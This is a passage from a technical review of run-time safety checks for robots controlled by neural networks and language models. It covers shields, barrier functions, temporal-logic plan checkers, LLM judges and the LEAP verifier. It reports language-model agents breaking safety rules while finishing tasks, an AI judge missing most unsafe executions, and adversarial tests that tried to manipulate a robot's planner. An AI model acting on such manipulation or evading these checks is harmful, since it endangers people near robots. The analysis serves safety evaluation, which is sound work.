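The experiments covered 480 scenarios of 20 simulated seconds each. Without the shield, the robot broke the rules 495 times when a person gave the orders and 560 times when a language model did, but it never broke them with the shield. A check took 0.095 milliseconds on average, out of the 20 available per step. The reported time for translation by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.58 milliseconds per step, seems far too short for a fresh call to a model of that size, but the shield's timing doesn't depend on it.

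The count of zero violations is less impressive than it looks, because the shield enforces the same rules. It confirms that the software does what the synthesis tool designed. The simulator also changes the slope by at most two levels per step, as the shield assumes, so these runs could not show what happens when that assumption fails. In 160 further scenarios with odd orders, such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo", Rodríguez and Sánchez counted between 17 and 36 instability events for each of four robot designs without a shield. They give no such counts with the shield, so these figures do not show whether the shield reduces falls.

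In those scenarios, the shield changed about 7% of actions and lowered the average speed level from 10.95 to 7.08. Explaining each correction to the language model that plans the robot's movements cut its repeated unsafe proposals from 42 to 17 on average.

### Barrier functions

Motor commands vary continuously, so a lookup table doesn't suit them well. Engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. A command passes if

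dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the edge, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it has to approach. If the command fails the test, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that passes.

Suppose the corridor robot is driving towards a wall at distance d and should stay at least 20 centimetres away. Then h = d − 0.2 is a suitable function. Driving at speed v shortens the distance at the rate v, so dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes

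v ≤ α(d − 0.2)

*Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) uses a filter of this kind with α = 0.75 to correct the velocities that a learned navigation program sends to a walking robot. At this value, the corridor robot's limit is 0.75 metres a second when it is 1.2 metres from the wall and 0.15 metres a second when it is 0.4 metres away. If its network outputs 1 metre a second at 1.2 metres, the filter reduces this to 0.75, but it doesn't change an output of 0.5. Even if the robot always drives at the limit, h shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.75t) and never reaches zero.

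The example assumes the robot can set its speed directly. Its motors actually have to follow the falling limit, which at 1.2 metres requires a deceleration of about 0.56 metres per second squared. The corridor robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so the simplification causes no problem here.

Any part of a robot arm's surface can hit an obstacle, and obstacles can have any shape. In *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues at Caltech (2026) construct h for a seven-jointed arm directly from a map of occupied space. They solve Poisson's equation, a standard equation of physics, with h set to zero on every obstacle's surface. The solution is smooth and positive throughout the free space. They place sample points all over the arm and impose the barrier condition at each one. To protect the parts of the arm between the points, they shrink the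 free space by the spacing of the points. An optimiser finds the joint velocities that meet all the conditions and are closest to the proposed ones.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, applied this filter to the commands from π0.5, the vision-language-action model that Qin and colleagues tested. Such models produce actions in batches, and a check on whole batches could not react to a hand that enters the workspace partway through one, so the filter works on individual commands at a faster rate. When the arm picks something up, the filter adds sample points for the object. On SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the filter raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2%, and task success also rose. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran it on a physical arm while obstacles moved and people interfered.

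The formal guarantee implies 100% only when its conditions hold: the map must enclose every obstacle, the arm must follow its velocity commands closely, and a grasped object must start out clear of its surroundings. The last condition fails whenever the arm lifts something off a table. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge this and rely in those cases on a weaker result, that the barrier condition steers an object that starts outside the safe region back towards it.

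Aaron Ames of Caltech, a co-author of both arm papers, has demonstrated similar filters on machines including ground vehicles, drones, aircraft, legged robots and humanoids, according to a seminar abstract from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems.

### Safe now, trapped a moment later

An action can pass its check and still leave the robot with no acceptable next action. Under FEARL's indoor rules, for example, the robot can't turn left or drive forward if its three leftmost rays all read 20 centimetres or less, and it can't turn right or drive forward if its three rightmost rays do. When both conditions hold, the robot has no permitted action, because it can't reverse and its list of actions doesn't include stopping.

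Barrier functions have a similar gap. Suppose the corridor robot faces a person instead of a wall, with h equal to 1, and the person walks towards it at 1.5 metres a second. The condition becomes v ≤ 0.75 − 1.5, so the robot has to back away at 0.75 metres a second or faster. The usual definition of a barrier function lets the controller choose any velocity, but a wall behind a real robot may stop it from backing away.

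A synthesised shield such as SafeTap's avoids these traps within its model, because it permits only moves that leave the robot in a winning position. For continuous motion, a common remedy is to follow each proposed motion with a fail-safe manoeuvre, usually braking to a standstill, and check the two together. The robot's software calculates the reachable sets of the robot and of the people nearby, which cover everywhere each could be at each moment until the robot has stopped. If the sets never overlap, the robot carries out the motion and stores the manoeuvre. If they overlap, or if the calculation isn't ready in time, the robot performs the manoeuvre it stored last. Pek and colleagues described such a scheme for self-driving cars in 2020.

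Suppose the corridor robot is driving at 1 metre a second towards a person 1.3 metres away, who can walk at up to 1.5 metres a second. The proposed motion is to continue at the same speed for a tenth of a second. Together with the appended stop, this takes 0.6 seconds, during which the robot covers 0.35 metres and the person at most 0.9. The total of 1.25 metres is less than the gap, so the motion passes the check. If the person walks straight at the robot at top speed, the gap a tenth of a second later is 1.05 metres. Another tenth of a second at full speed would again need 1.25 metres, so the check fails. The robot then carries out the stored stop, which needs only 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 metre, and comes to rest before the two meet.

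A robot that starts at rest therefore always has a verified stop available, by the same reasoning as with a loop invariant. The 1.25 metres also match the distance given by Mitsch and colleagues' theorem for constant speed. Calculating at run time lets the software use the actual layout. If a row of cabinets separates the person from the robot, the person's reachable set includes only the places they can get to by walking around the cabinets, so the robot can keep moving at a distance that would be too short under the general formula.

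All this assumes that the robot can safely stand still, which a humanoid in mid-stride may not be able to do. It also assumes a limit on how obstacles around the robot move. Zewe (2026), in *Planning system ensures a robot's flight path will remain collision-free*, reports that MIT researchers have developed a drone planner with a formal guarantee against collisions, even in unmapped places with unknown moving obstacles. That guarantee must still assume a limit on the obstacles' speed, because no flight path would be safe if they could move arbitrarily fast.

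Reachable sets normally come from equations for the robot's motion, which may be inaccurate or unavailable. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, instead calculate them from recorded data, for robots that a language model directs towards a goal. For example, if a robot told to drive straight ahead at 1 metre a second has always travelled between 9 and 11 centimetres in a tenth of a second, then after five such commands it should be between 45 and 55 centimetres further on. The guarantee depends on the recordings, so data from a dry floor would give a reachable set that is too small for a wet floor.

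### Getting out of a cul-de-sac

A stored stop keeps the robot safe but doesn't help it finish its task. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) studied the simple case of a small wheeled robot in a cul-de-sac. A robot that reacts to one obstacle at a time can keep turning from one wall towards the next indefinitely without getting out. They gave their robot a model checker that plans two to four steps ahead.

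When an obstacle interrupts the robot's straight path, its software builds a model of at most 15 states from the latest laser scan. Each state is the outcome of a short sequence of turns and straight drives. The model checker then tests the formula

¬(safe U (safe ∧ horizon))

where U means "until" and "horizon" means that the way ahead is clear as far as the laser can detect. The formula states that no sequence of safe states leads to open space. If that is false, the counterexample is a sequence that does, and the robot uses it as its plan.

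In an earlier project with a simulated car and the standard model checker SPIN, the check took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and passing messages took about 3 seconds. Chandler and colleagues therefore built a minimal checker into the robot's code. Planning took at most 21.62 milliseconds, within the 100-millisecond deadline, and the search needed at most 372 bytes of memory.

The version of the robot with the model checker never collided in 45 runs out of a cul-de-sac, while the purely reactive version collided three times in 45 runs. This is weak evidence by itself, because if the two versions were equally good, all three collisions would still fall on the reactive side about one time in eight. But when the robots roamed a small arena for five minutes at a time, the reactive version had six further collisions and spent 89 seconds of one run and 79 seconds of another in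 the cul-de-sac. The model-checking version had no collisions and always turned away, though it once needed three plans in a row. Its guarantees assume still surroundings, limited sensor noise and reasonably accurate movement. It also has no destination, and an attempt to add one proved brittle.

Vision-language-action models can end up in a cul-de-sac of their own. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, define a "safe dead end" as an action that passes the immediate safety check but after which the model has no chance of completing the task safely. Another controller might still manage it. In the simplest version of their theory, the right score for an action is

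(probability that the model picks it) × (probability that the model then finishes safely)

The model might assign 0.7 to squeezing past the person on the phone and 0.3 to backing out. If squeezing past never finishes safely and backing out does so half the time, multiplying each value by its rate of safe completion gives scores of 0 and 0.15, so the robot should back out.

Calculating the second factor exactly would mean simulating the future at every step. Their practical method, VICS-G, substitutes a rough score based on recent events, such as failed moves and collisions, and intervenes only when there is a warning sign, for example when the model is about to repeat a move that has just failed. They tested it in six simulated household settings. In the setting with the largest gain, finding objects, the results were:

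| Method | Tasks completed | Mean safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 78.0% | 7.97 |
| Scoring immediate safety only | 67.5% | 0.93 |
| VICS-G | 75.5% | 3.39 |

Across all six settings, VICS-G reduced the safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% and kept task completion within 2.5 percentage points of the model's own rate. Scoring immediate safety alone lowered the cost much more, but completion fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points and episodes became shorter, so some of the reduction came from episodes that ended before the task was done.

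It is less clear that looking ahead produced the improvement. When Nguyen and colleagues switched off only the score for the future, violations rose in five of the six settings, but in the sixth, object finding, both safety and completion improved. A variant that does simulate a few futures, but only at one decision per task, raised the number of tasks completed without a safety violation from 48 to 52 out of 172. None of these methods produces a certificate. The software approximates the ideal check described in the theory, with no guarantee about the error.

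### Time, lost performance and wrong estimates

A run-time check must finish before the next command is due. SafeTap's lookup would easily fit in a loop that runs 1,000 times a second, like the one that drives the actuators of Figure's humanoid. Chandler and colleagues' planner would be too slow even for 200 commands a second, but it plans escape routes, which is a tactical decision that can be made less often.

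Checks also make robots slower, as in SafeTap, or less successful, as in FEARL. One reason is that the network was trained without the filter, so it keeps proposing actions that the filter will change. *CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025) describes training a network with the barrier condition in force. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter at run time. This removes the conflict between network and filter but leaves each command unchecked, so confidence in the robot again depends on its trials.

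A run-time check uses the state that the sensors measure. If a camera overestimates the distance to the wall by 30 centimetres, the barrier filter with a margin of 20 centimetres lets the corridor robot touch the wall at up to 7.5 centimetres a second, even though every command passes the check. An engineer can add the largest possible error to the margin, as with the safe distances in the last section, but the robot then stays half a metre away from everything it measures correctly, so it cannot reach its charger.

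## Experiments on plans that pass a check and fail in execution

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has to produce its own specification, plan and list of facts about the room, usually within seconds and often with a language model. A plan checker assumes that the specification and the facts are correct, so the robot can still do the wrong thing even when the checker accepts its plan and people read and approve it.

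### One request, four translations

If somebody asks the corridor robot to "bring the cup without disturbing anyone", the request goes through four translations before the robot moves, and each can introduce an error that doesn't change the plan checker's result.

1. Words to logic. A language model writes F delivered ∧ G ¬touching: the robot eventually delivers the cup and never touches anyone. "Disturbing" has become "touching", so a robot that shuffles noisily back and forth behind the person on the phone meets the specification.
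2. Logic to plan. The planner returns the steps from the kitchen to the office, and a validator checks them. No action in the planning model has "touching" among its effects, so "touching" stays false throughout and the plan passes. Any other route would pass this part of the check too.
3. Symbols to perceived objects. There are two cups in the kitchen, and the vision software attaches the name "cup" to the one that somebody left there yesterday. The validator works only with the name, so the plan is equally valid for both cups.
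4. Plan steps to motion. "Go to the corridor" becomes a path with a sharp turn, and some of the coffee lands on the caller's shoes. The plan contains the same step however fast the robot takes the turn.

Grounding links a symbol to the sensor readings or physical facts it stands for, and problems with it usually arise in the third translation. The software has to attach a name such as "cup" to one particular object and work out whether a fact such as "holding cup" is currently true. Quartey points out that planners treat missing facts as false, even though a camera's failure to detect a book is not evidence that there is no book.

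According to Quartey, even a plan that a synthesis tool has made "correct by construction" is correct only relative to its specification, grounding and action model. The experiments below measure how often one of these is wrong.

### Testing rules, plans and executions separately

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests household agents driven by language models at three levels. First, the model translates a safety rule from English into a temporal-logic formula. A program checks whether the result is logically equivalent to a formula written by experts, so a correct answer counts even if it is written differently. Next, the model plans 91 long household tasks in the simulator VirtualHome, five times each, and a checker compares every plan with the rules. Finally, agents carry out 211 tasks, again five times each, in a second simulator, AI2-THOR, which models distances and collisions.

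These are the results for the five models that took all three tests as text-only agents:

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe executions | Safe and successful executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
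| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

GPT-5.5 mistranslated more than a quarter of the rules, and about a tenth of its plans and a third of its executions were unsafe. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the five models at translating rules and at planning, but about two thirds of its executions broke a rule. Success at translation and planning was therefore a poor predictor of safe execution. The absolute numbers are probably out of date, because newer models have since replaced all five and the two most recent of the five did much better in execution than the other three.

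Subtracting one column of the table from the next doesn't give the share of plans that pass the check and then fail, because the plans and the executions come from different tasks in different simulators. Zhan and colleagues don't report how often the same agent passes one level and fails the next on the same task. Their results do show how often an agent broke a rule while completing a task. GPT-5.5 reached the goal in 67.8% of its executions but did so safely in only 51.7%, so about a quarter of its successes broke a rule, compared with four fifths for Claude Sonnet 4.

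GPT-5, an earlier model, correctly translated 99.3% of rules about order, such as "if the oven is on, it must be turned off eventually", but only 36.7% of rules about forbidden states. Within the forbidden-state rules, models did much worse on conditional rules than on flat prohibitions. To translate "If the stove is on, paper must not be nearby", a model must pick the right trigger, attach it to the right objects and make the implication hold at every moment.

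Formulas that are each correct can also conflict when combined. One sample task in *SENTINEL* has the goal that the oven is on with a saucepan on top, and a rule that an oven that is on must eventually be turned off. A plan that ends once it reaches the goal obeys the rule only if somebody turns the oven off afterwards, so whether it passes depends on the checker's convention about what happens after the last step.

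### A candle, a towel and a wine bottle

In 20 of the execution tasks, the agent had to put a lit candle on a shelf or counter in a bathroom, and a rule required the candle to stay at least half a metre from anything flammable. None of GPT-5's 100 attempts was both safe and successful. In one of them, the steps "pick up the candle, go to the counter, put it down" did not mention a nearby towel, and the program that turned the steps into movements planned a path past it because its path planning had no information about the rule.

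Zhan and colleagues then added a simple shield that put out the candle whenever a flammable object came into view nearby. The shield still failed in most of the candle tasks. The camera often wasn't pointing at the towel, and the shield didn't cover other rules, such as those about collisions. Putting out the candle would also defeat the purpose of any task in which somebody needs its light.

Another agent picked up a wine bottle and then had a collision while opening an overhead cabinet door with the bottle in its hand. Opening the cabinet first might not help, because the open door could block the way to the bottle. Whether either order is safe depends on the positions of the arm, the bottle and the door, and the symbolic plan includes none of these.

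Agents that received a camera image after every step broke fewer rules than text-only agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of safe executions rose from 30.7% to 55.1%, while task success fell from 58.0% to 51.5%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that images help an agent notice hazards. But the text-only agents fixed their whole sequence of actions before starting, while those with images chose each action after seeing the result of the last one. Some of the improvement may come from that feedback rather than from vision.

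The experiments leave out most grounding errors. Both kinds of agent start with an accurate list of the objects and their coordinates, and the checker reads whether each symbol is true directly from the simulator. A physical robot has to get this information from its sensors, so its failure rate could well be higher.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, separates formal guarantees from statistical evidence and from merely empirical evidence. SENTINEL uses formal logic, but its results are empirical because it checks only sampled attempts. It merges the attempts at a task into a tree and checks formulas that begin "on all paths", which cover only the paths in that tree. If an agent does something dangerous in one attempt out of ten, five attempts will miss it 59% of the time. Experiments like this can show that a failure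 exists, estimate how common it is on the chosen tasks and compare agents, but they cannot show that an agent never fails. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss violations.

### A logical checker behind the language model

The obvious response to unreliable planners is to have a logical checker accept or reject the actions a language model proposes. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. A language model translates safety constraints from English into temporal logic, and people can review the formulas before the robot uses them. The software then turns the formulas into an automaton, as synthesis tools do. If the planning model proposes an action that would take the automaton into a violating state, the Safety Chip removes the action and returns an explanation, so that the model can propose another. Yang and colleagues tested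 the system in VirtualHome and on a physical robot, and report that the agents strictly followed the constraints.

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), automates more of the work. Its designers start with general rules, such as not harming people. A second language model, which does not receive the user's messages, takes these rules and a map of the robot's surroundings and writes formulas about specific places and objects there. A synthesis step then checks the proposed plan against the formulas and, if they conflict, produces a compliant plan that departs as little as possible from the request.

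Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a physical robot against attempts to manipulate the planning model into harmful behaviour. They designed the tests to be close to the worst case. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92% to below 2.5%, without harming performance on harmless requests.

The synthesis step guarantees that the plan complies with the formulas, so plans that pass the check and fail in execution presumably result from a wrong formula or a wrong map. These come from the first and third translations, both of which are performed by a language model or a vision system. If the map labels a person on a bench as a coat, a rule about people produces no formula for that spot. The check also doesn't cover the robot's motion, so the robot may drive past somebody too fast even if its plan complies with every formula.

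### After the route check

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) checks the route as well as the plan. A language model proposes a symbolic plan, and the validator VAL either accepts it or identifies the first action that fails, and the model then repairs that action. The navigation package Nav2 converts each accepted action into a sequence of waypoints, and another check compares these with a formula in signal temporal logic.

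That formula is meant to state requirements like "without disturbing anyone" precisely. Software generated it from recordings of people steering robots among pedestrians. The software made deliberately worse copies of the recordings, then searched for a formula that separates the originals from the copies. The resulting formula has 17 conditions that must always be true, for example that the robot keeps at least 48 centimetres of clearance.

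The check is a rough definition of good behaviour. When Nukapotula and colleagues applied it to recordings from a navigation simulator, it flagged 51.8% of the 1,696 contacts with people, but also 22.3% of the recordings in which nobody was touched. It was still useful as a filter on two existing navigation programs. With one of them, the share of episodes that ended in a collision fell from 38.1% to 18.5%, and the success rate dropped by about one percentage point.

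The goal can also change before the validator runs. In some test tasks, the goal uses one word, such as "hot", where the planning model uses another, such as "heated", and a language model rewrites the goal to match. EvoPlan solved 98.5% of a set of simulated household tasks with such mismatches, while a classical planner without the rewriting solved 44%. But VAL receives only the rewritten goal, so if the language model picked the wrong word, VAL would accept a plan that achieves the wrong goal.

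The published outline of the code shows what happens to each action:

1. Check that its preconditions are true in the planner's current state.
2. Ask Nav2 for a route.
3. Calculate the margin by which the route satisfies the learned formula. If the margin is negative, report a failure and plan again.
4. Send the route to the robot.
5. Add the action's effects to the planner's state.

The effects in step 5 come from the planning model, and nothing between steps 4 and 5 measures whether they occurred. Nukapotula and colleagues state that they do not certify the effects of individual skills. If the corridor robot used this loop and the cup slipped from its gripper, the planner's state would still contain "holding cup", and any later step that requires it would pass its check.

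A separate monitor runs during execution and can trigger a new plan, which covers part of this gap. In the trials, it reported two kinds of failure: a blocked route and a person too close to every possible route. Both concern driving, so neither report would reveal that a gripper is empty or that a door has stayed shut.

In five simulated trials, the robot had to find an object at an unknown position, and it succeeded in four. In another five, it had to find and inspect objects, and it succeeded in three. In all three failed trials, the plan was valid, but Nav2 aborted navigation before the robot reached a destination.

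In five further missions, the simulated robot drove through a factory among 9 to 15 walking pedestrians with the learned formula in force. It completed every planned route and had one collision. In three missions, however, it came closer to a pedestrian than the formula's limit of 48 centimetres. The closest distances were 40 centimetres, 37 centimetres and, in the mission with the collision, 5 centimetres. A route that satisfies the formula when the robot sets off can violate it later if a pedestrian walks towards the robot.

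On a physical robot in an office, a simpler monitor with a one-metre limit replaced the learned formula for triggering new plans. When someone stepped in the way, the robot issued a new navigation command after a median of 220 milliseconds, while repairing the plan took a median of 18 seconds. The robot made no contact in the six complete runs, but the smallest clearance the monitor measured was 2.5 centimetres.

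### Letting people inspect the interpretation

The errors in the first and third translations would be easier to catch if a person could see the robot's interpretation before it moved. Quartey describes a system built for this, LIMP (Language Instruction Grounding for Motion Planning). A language model turns the instruction into a temporal-logic formula in which every object carries a description, such as "the yellow cabinet above the fridge next to the stove". Vision models search images from an earlier tour of the building for everything that matches, and eight geometric tests, such as "above" and "between", eliminate the wrong candidates. A planner then treats regions the instruction forbids as obstacles.

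The user can check the object descriptions and an English version of the task's structure, which fixed rules generate from the formula's automaton. If either is wrong, the user says so and the language model tries again. For the request about the cup, the user would read something like "never touch a person" and could object that this isn't what "disturbing" means.

This depends on the user noticing. Even a careful reader may miss the problem with F (kitchen ∧ F fridge), a natural translation of "go to the kitchen, then the fridge". The formula also allows the robot to visit the fridge before the kitchen, as long as it returns to the fridge afterwards. That is harmless with a fridge, but it can be a problem if the robot has to visit a washbasin before it enters an operating theatre.

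Quartey and co-authors tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments, without any corrections from users. They counted a plan as successful if it met all of the instruction's requirements on order and place:

| Kind of instruction | Number | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed object descriptions | 24 | 79% | 75% |
| Indirect or complex wording | 25 | 76% | 96% |
| Simple, structured wording | 25 | 100% | 100% |
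| Complex order of events | 37 | 65% | 35% |
| Order of events and spatial descriptions | 39 | 79% | 38% |

NLMap-SayCan is a planner in which the language model chooses the steps directly. It did better than LIMP on indirect requests, where the robot has to guess what the person would like, such as when someone mentions liking fruit and asks for a suitable item to be put on the yellow sofa. LIMP did much better when the instruction restricted the order of events or told the robot to avoid something.

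LIMP's percentages amount to about 118 successful plans out of 150. By a separate measure, about 130 of its plans had their steps in the order the instructor intended. At least 12 plans therefore had the right order but were still unsuccessful. This is closer than any figure in SENTINEL to a count of plans that pass a check and then fail. These figures cover only the plans themselves, so they exclude cases in which the plan was right but the robot dropped the object.

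According to Quartey, misclassifications by the vision models are the main source of error in locating objects. Users can see the chosen objects in a three-dimensional view, but the system as tested doesn't let them correct a wrong choice. The system also interprets "left of" and "in front of" as seen from the map's origin. If a user facing the other way asks for "the cup left of the kettle", the system can choose the wrong cup even though the English description on the screen matches the user's words exactly.

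LIMP also assumes that nothing has moved since the tour. REALM, another system in the thesis, updates the map after each planned action by moving the object to where the plan should have left it. Its test used simulated manipulation and computer-generated images of the result, so the test shows that the map stays consistent from one instruction to the next. If the cup had slipped, the map would still show it on the desk unless new observations corrected the map.

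### Skills that predict their own effects

EvoPlan's loop adds the effects that the planning model lists for an action. PACTS (Predicate-Action Skills), also from Quartey's thesis, replaces that fixed list with a prediction based on the current camera image. In each control cycle, a neural network generates a short series of movements and, for each coming step, a number between 0 and 1 for every relevant fact. The robot carries out the first movement. The planner then updates its current state, counting a fact as true if its number for the next step is above 0.5. If a fact that the plan depends on becomes false, the planner makes a new plan.

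The network generates movements and facts together because they depend on each other. For example, a robot may grasp a cup if it approaches from the left but knock it over if it approaches from the right. Two separate networks could choose the approach from the right and still predict that the robot will end up holding the cup.

In a simulated task, the robot had to press a button to open a barrier and then push two blocks into position. In its best configuration, PACTS reached the maximum score in all seven test runs and predicted the facts with 93.8% accuracy. Separate networks for movements and facts averaged 83% of the maximum score, with 79.4% accuracy.

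Results were mixed on two more realistic simulated tasks, one in a kitchen and one with a coffee machine. One configuration of PACTS scored slightly higher than the separate networks (0.96 against 0.93) and was more accurate (90.7% against 84.0%). Another configuration scored lower than the separate networks (0.91 against 0.99) and was less accurate (82.5% against 88.3%). With seven runs per task, score differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

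Another test is more relevant to the gap after dispatch. It checked whether the predicted facts came true once the robot had carried out the generated movements. Quartey reports near-perfect agreement, well above the result of always guessing each fact's usual value. In one simulated run, a "gremlin" shut the barrier while the robot was pushing a block. The predictions changed, and the planner added another button press. A physical robot also packed coloured cubes into a container, including combinations it had never practised as a whole, but this was a demonstration with no reported success rate.

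PACTS narrows the gap but does not close it. After a movement, the planner receives the facts that the network predicted before it. The system ends a skill when these predictions match the skill's intended effects, without using the camera image taken after the last movement. The next prediction does use that image, so an error may last only a moment. But the image may not show whether the predicted facts are true, for instance if the gripper hides the cup. Quartey describes the reported facts as predictions rather than independent measurements of success, and adds that people still have to supply the list of facts and the planning model.

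An engineer could add an independent measurement, such as a force sensor in the gripper that must register a weight before "holding cup" becomes true. The planner's state would then depend on a reading taken after the attempted grasp. The state could still be wrong, because the sensor would also register a weight if the gripper had picked up the sugar bowl.

### A learned judge instead of a proof

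All these systems have trouble with "disturbing" because a formula covers only the facts that somebody has put into it, and nobody can list every way of disturbing a person. LEASH (November 2026) replaces proof for this purpose with a learned judge, which decides what passes each of three gates, one for tasks, one for actions and one for commits. Such a judge could reject a robot's shuffling about behind somebody on the phone even though no rule covers it. However, it produces no certificate that anyone could recheck, and it can make the same kinds of mistake as the model that proposed the action.

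To measure how serious such mistakes can be, Zhan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 both to control an agent and to judge its executions. The judge correctly labelled 95% of the safe executions but misjudged nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either labelling them safe or attributing the problem to the wrong part. When the agent could revise its behaviour up to three times, the judge's feedback raised the share of safe executions by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 10.8 for counterexamples from the logical checker. Both kinds of feedback raised task success by about the same amount.

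The comparison favours the logical checker somewhat, because the checker's formulas also define which executions count as unsafe. A hazard missing from the formulas would not count against either the checker or the judge. The comparison tests only one judge in one simulator, so the 83% can't be assumed to hold for LEASH. But a buyer who relies on a learned judge needs the same figure for that judge, measured on hazards its developers didn't choose.

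## Experiments that check each motion before the robot moves

A plan step such as "pick up the cup" doesn't specify where the fingers go, how hard they press or what path the arm takes. LEAP (Lean-as-Policy), released by Fan and colleagues in November 2026, is the fullest published attempt to certify these details, down to the joint commands.

### Five steps from camera image to joint command

1. Observe. Vision software measures the scene. LEAP stores each quantity as an interval together with the evidence for it, for example a cup's mass as 0.32 to 0.40 kilograms. A quantity that nothing has measured stays unknown.
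2. Formulate. A language model writes a short program in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The program contains no motion. It describes the set of all valid motions through inequalities about the goal (the cup ends up lifted), the physics (it doesn't slip) and the robot (no joint exceeds its limits). The physical laws come from a shared library, and Lean rejects any inequality that mixes units.
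3. Solve. A numerical search proposes a motion from the set. If several qualify, it picks the one with the highest estimated chance of success or the one that best fits the user's preferences.
4. Verify. A checker tests the proposed motion against every inequality, for every scene that the intervals allow.
5. Execute. The robot carries out exactly the joint commands that passed, once. What it then observes updates the intervals for the next motion.

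Write q for a motion, Θ for the set of scenes that the intervals allow, and B(q) for everything the robot might actually do when commanded to perform q, given its limited accuracy. Each inequality has the form g ≥ 0, and a motion q is valid if

g(q′, θ) ≥ 0 for every inequality g, every q′ in B(q) and every scene θ in Θ

A mug has many valid grasps, at the rim, the handle or the side, and the set contains all of them.

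### A grip that holds one cup and drops another

Two fingers hold a cup by friction if

2μN ≥ mg

where μ is the friction coefficient, N the force of each finger, m the cup's mass and g gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. With μ = 0.5 and N = 3.5 newtons, the left-hand side is 3.5 newtons. A 0.32 kilogram cup weighs 3.14 newtons, so the grip holds it. A 0.40 kilogram cup weighs 3.92 newtons and slips. If the robot knows only that the mass lies between the two, the margin 2μN − mg lies anywhere from −0.42 to +0.36 newtons. The lower end is negative, so the verifier withholds the certificate and names the friction inequality as the reason.

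Squeezing with 4 newtons raises the lower end to +0.08, so the inequality holds for every mass in the interval. But if the friction coefficient is also uncertain, say between 0.4 and 0.5, the fingers need 4.9 newtons. The inequality also assumes that the cup hangs still. If the arm accelerates upwards at 1 metre per second squared, the heavier cup needs 4.32 newtons and slips out of a 4-newton grip that satisfies the inequality. The specification for LEAP's own cup demonstration covers this case, but only because a person or a program included equations of motion in it.

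### Certified, estimated and proved

The 3.5-newton grip might still work, since it holds any cup up to 0.357 kilograms. When the intervals are too wide for a certificate, LEAP's verifier can draw sample scenes and count how often every inequality holds. If all masses in the interval were equally likely, the grip would hold in 46% of cases. With 46 successes in 100 samples, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 37% to 56%. Fan and colleagues call such a plan chance-estimated. The estimate depends on a guess about which masses are likely, whereas a certificate only needs the interval to be right. Before each episode, the experimenters decide whether the robot may run only certified plans or also chance-estimated plans with a success rate above some threshold.

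Certified plans can also differ in how much software must be trusted. The quickest check is a compiled program that bounds each inequality with exact integer arithmetic, so no rounding error can turn a negative margin into a positive one. This requires trusting the program and its compilation. On request, Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every step of a proof, also checks a theorem that all the inequalities hold over the whole set of scenes and executions. This leaves less code to trust, but the inequalities are the same, so if the glass is wet and the friction coefficient is really 0.3, the 4-newton grip fails with either kind of certificate.

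Fan and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the check. One is that the true scene can lie outside the intervals, as it does with wet glass. Another is that the cup could clip the kettle while moving between the checked points.

The cup demonstration was not verified from end to end, and Fan and colleagues describe it as an illustration. A robot arm had to pick up a transparent cup while keeping it upright, first empty and then with water in it. Doubling the assumed mass left only the side grasp, because a rim grasp would have had to reach 26 millimetres down the glass instead of 13, and a handle grasp would have needed 43 millimetres of a bar that is 23 millimetres long. The arm lifted the full cup from the side. When a language model controlled the arm directly, it put the gripper into the water. But the operator had set the grasps for the empty cup by hand. For the full cup, Lean checked a lift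 of 3 centimetres, and the operator then set the 6-centimetre lift and the gripper opening, neither of which was verified.

### Three balls and thirty recordings

In the physical trials with reported success rates, a robot arm had to put a tennis ball, a baseball or a golf ball into a bowl and then put the bowl on a plate. LEAP completed 13 of 15 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which chose one gripper position per call, completed 5 and never succeeded with the baseball. The difference is too large to attribute to luck, but the two systems differ in more than verification. None of the published comparisons tests LEAP with its verifier switched off, so they don't show how much of its success comes from checking, from the solver, or from asking the model for constraints rather than positions.

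A second test measures the check more directly. People steered the arm through each task ten times, succeeding five times and failing five times, and LEAP classified each recording before the arm replayed it. All 30 classifications were correct. This is good evidence that the specifications for these tasks separated good motions from bad ones, though a checker with a 5% error rate would still classify all 30 correctly about a fifth of the time.

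GPT-6 Astra, given the same input, was right about 2 of the 30. This is strange, because guessing yes or no would get about 15 right, and reversing the model's answers would get 28. Perhaps a correct answer required more than a yes or no. Fan and colleagues don't explain the result, and it is a poor baseline until someone does.

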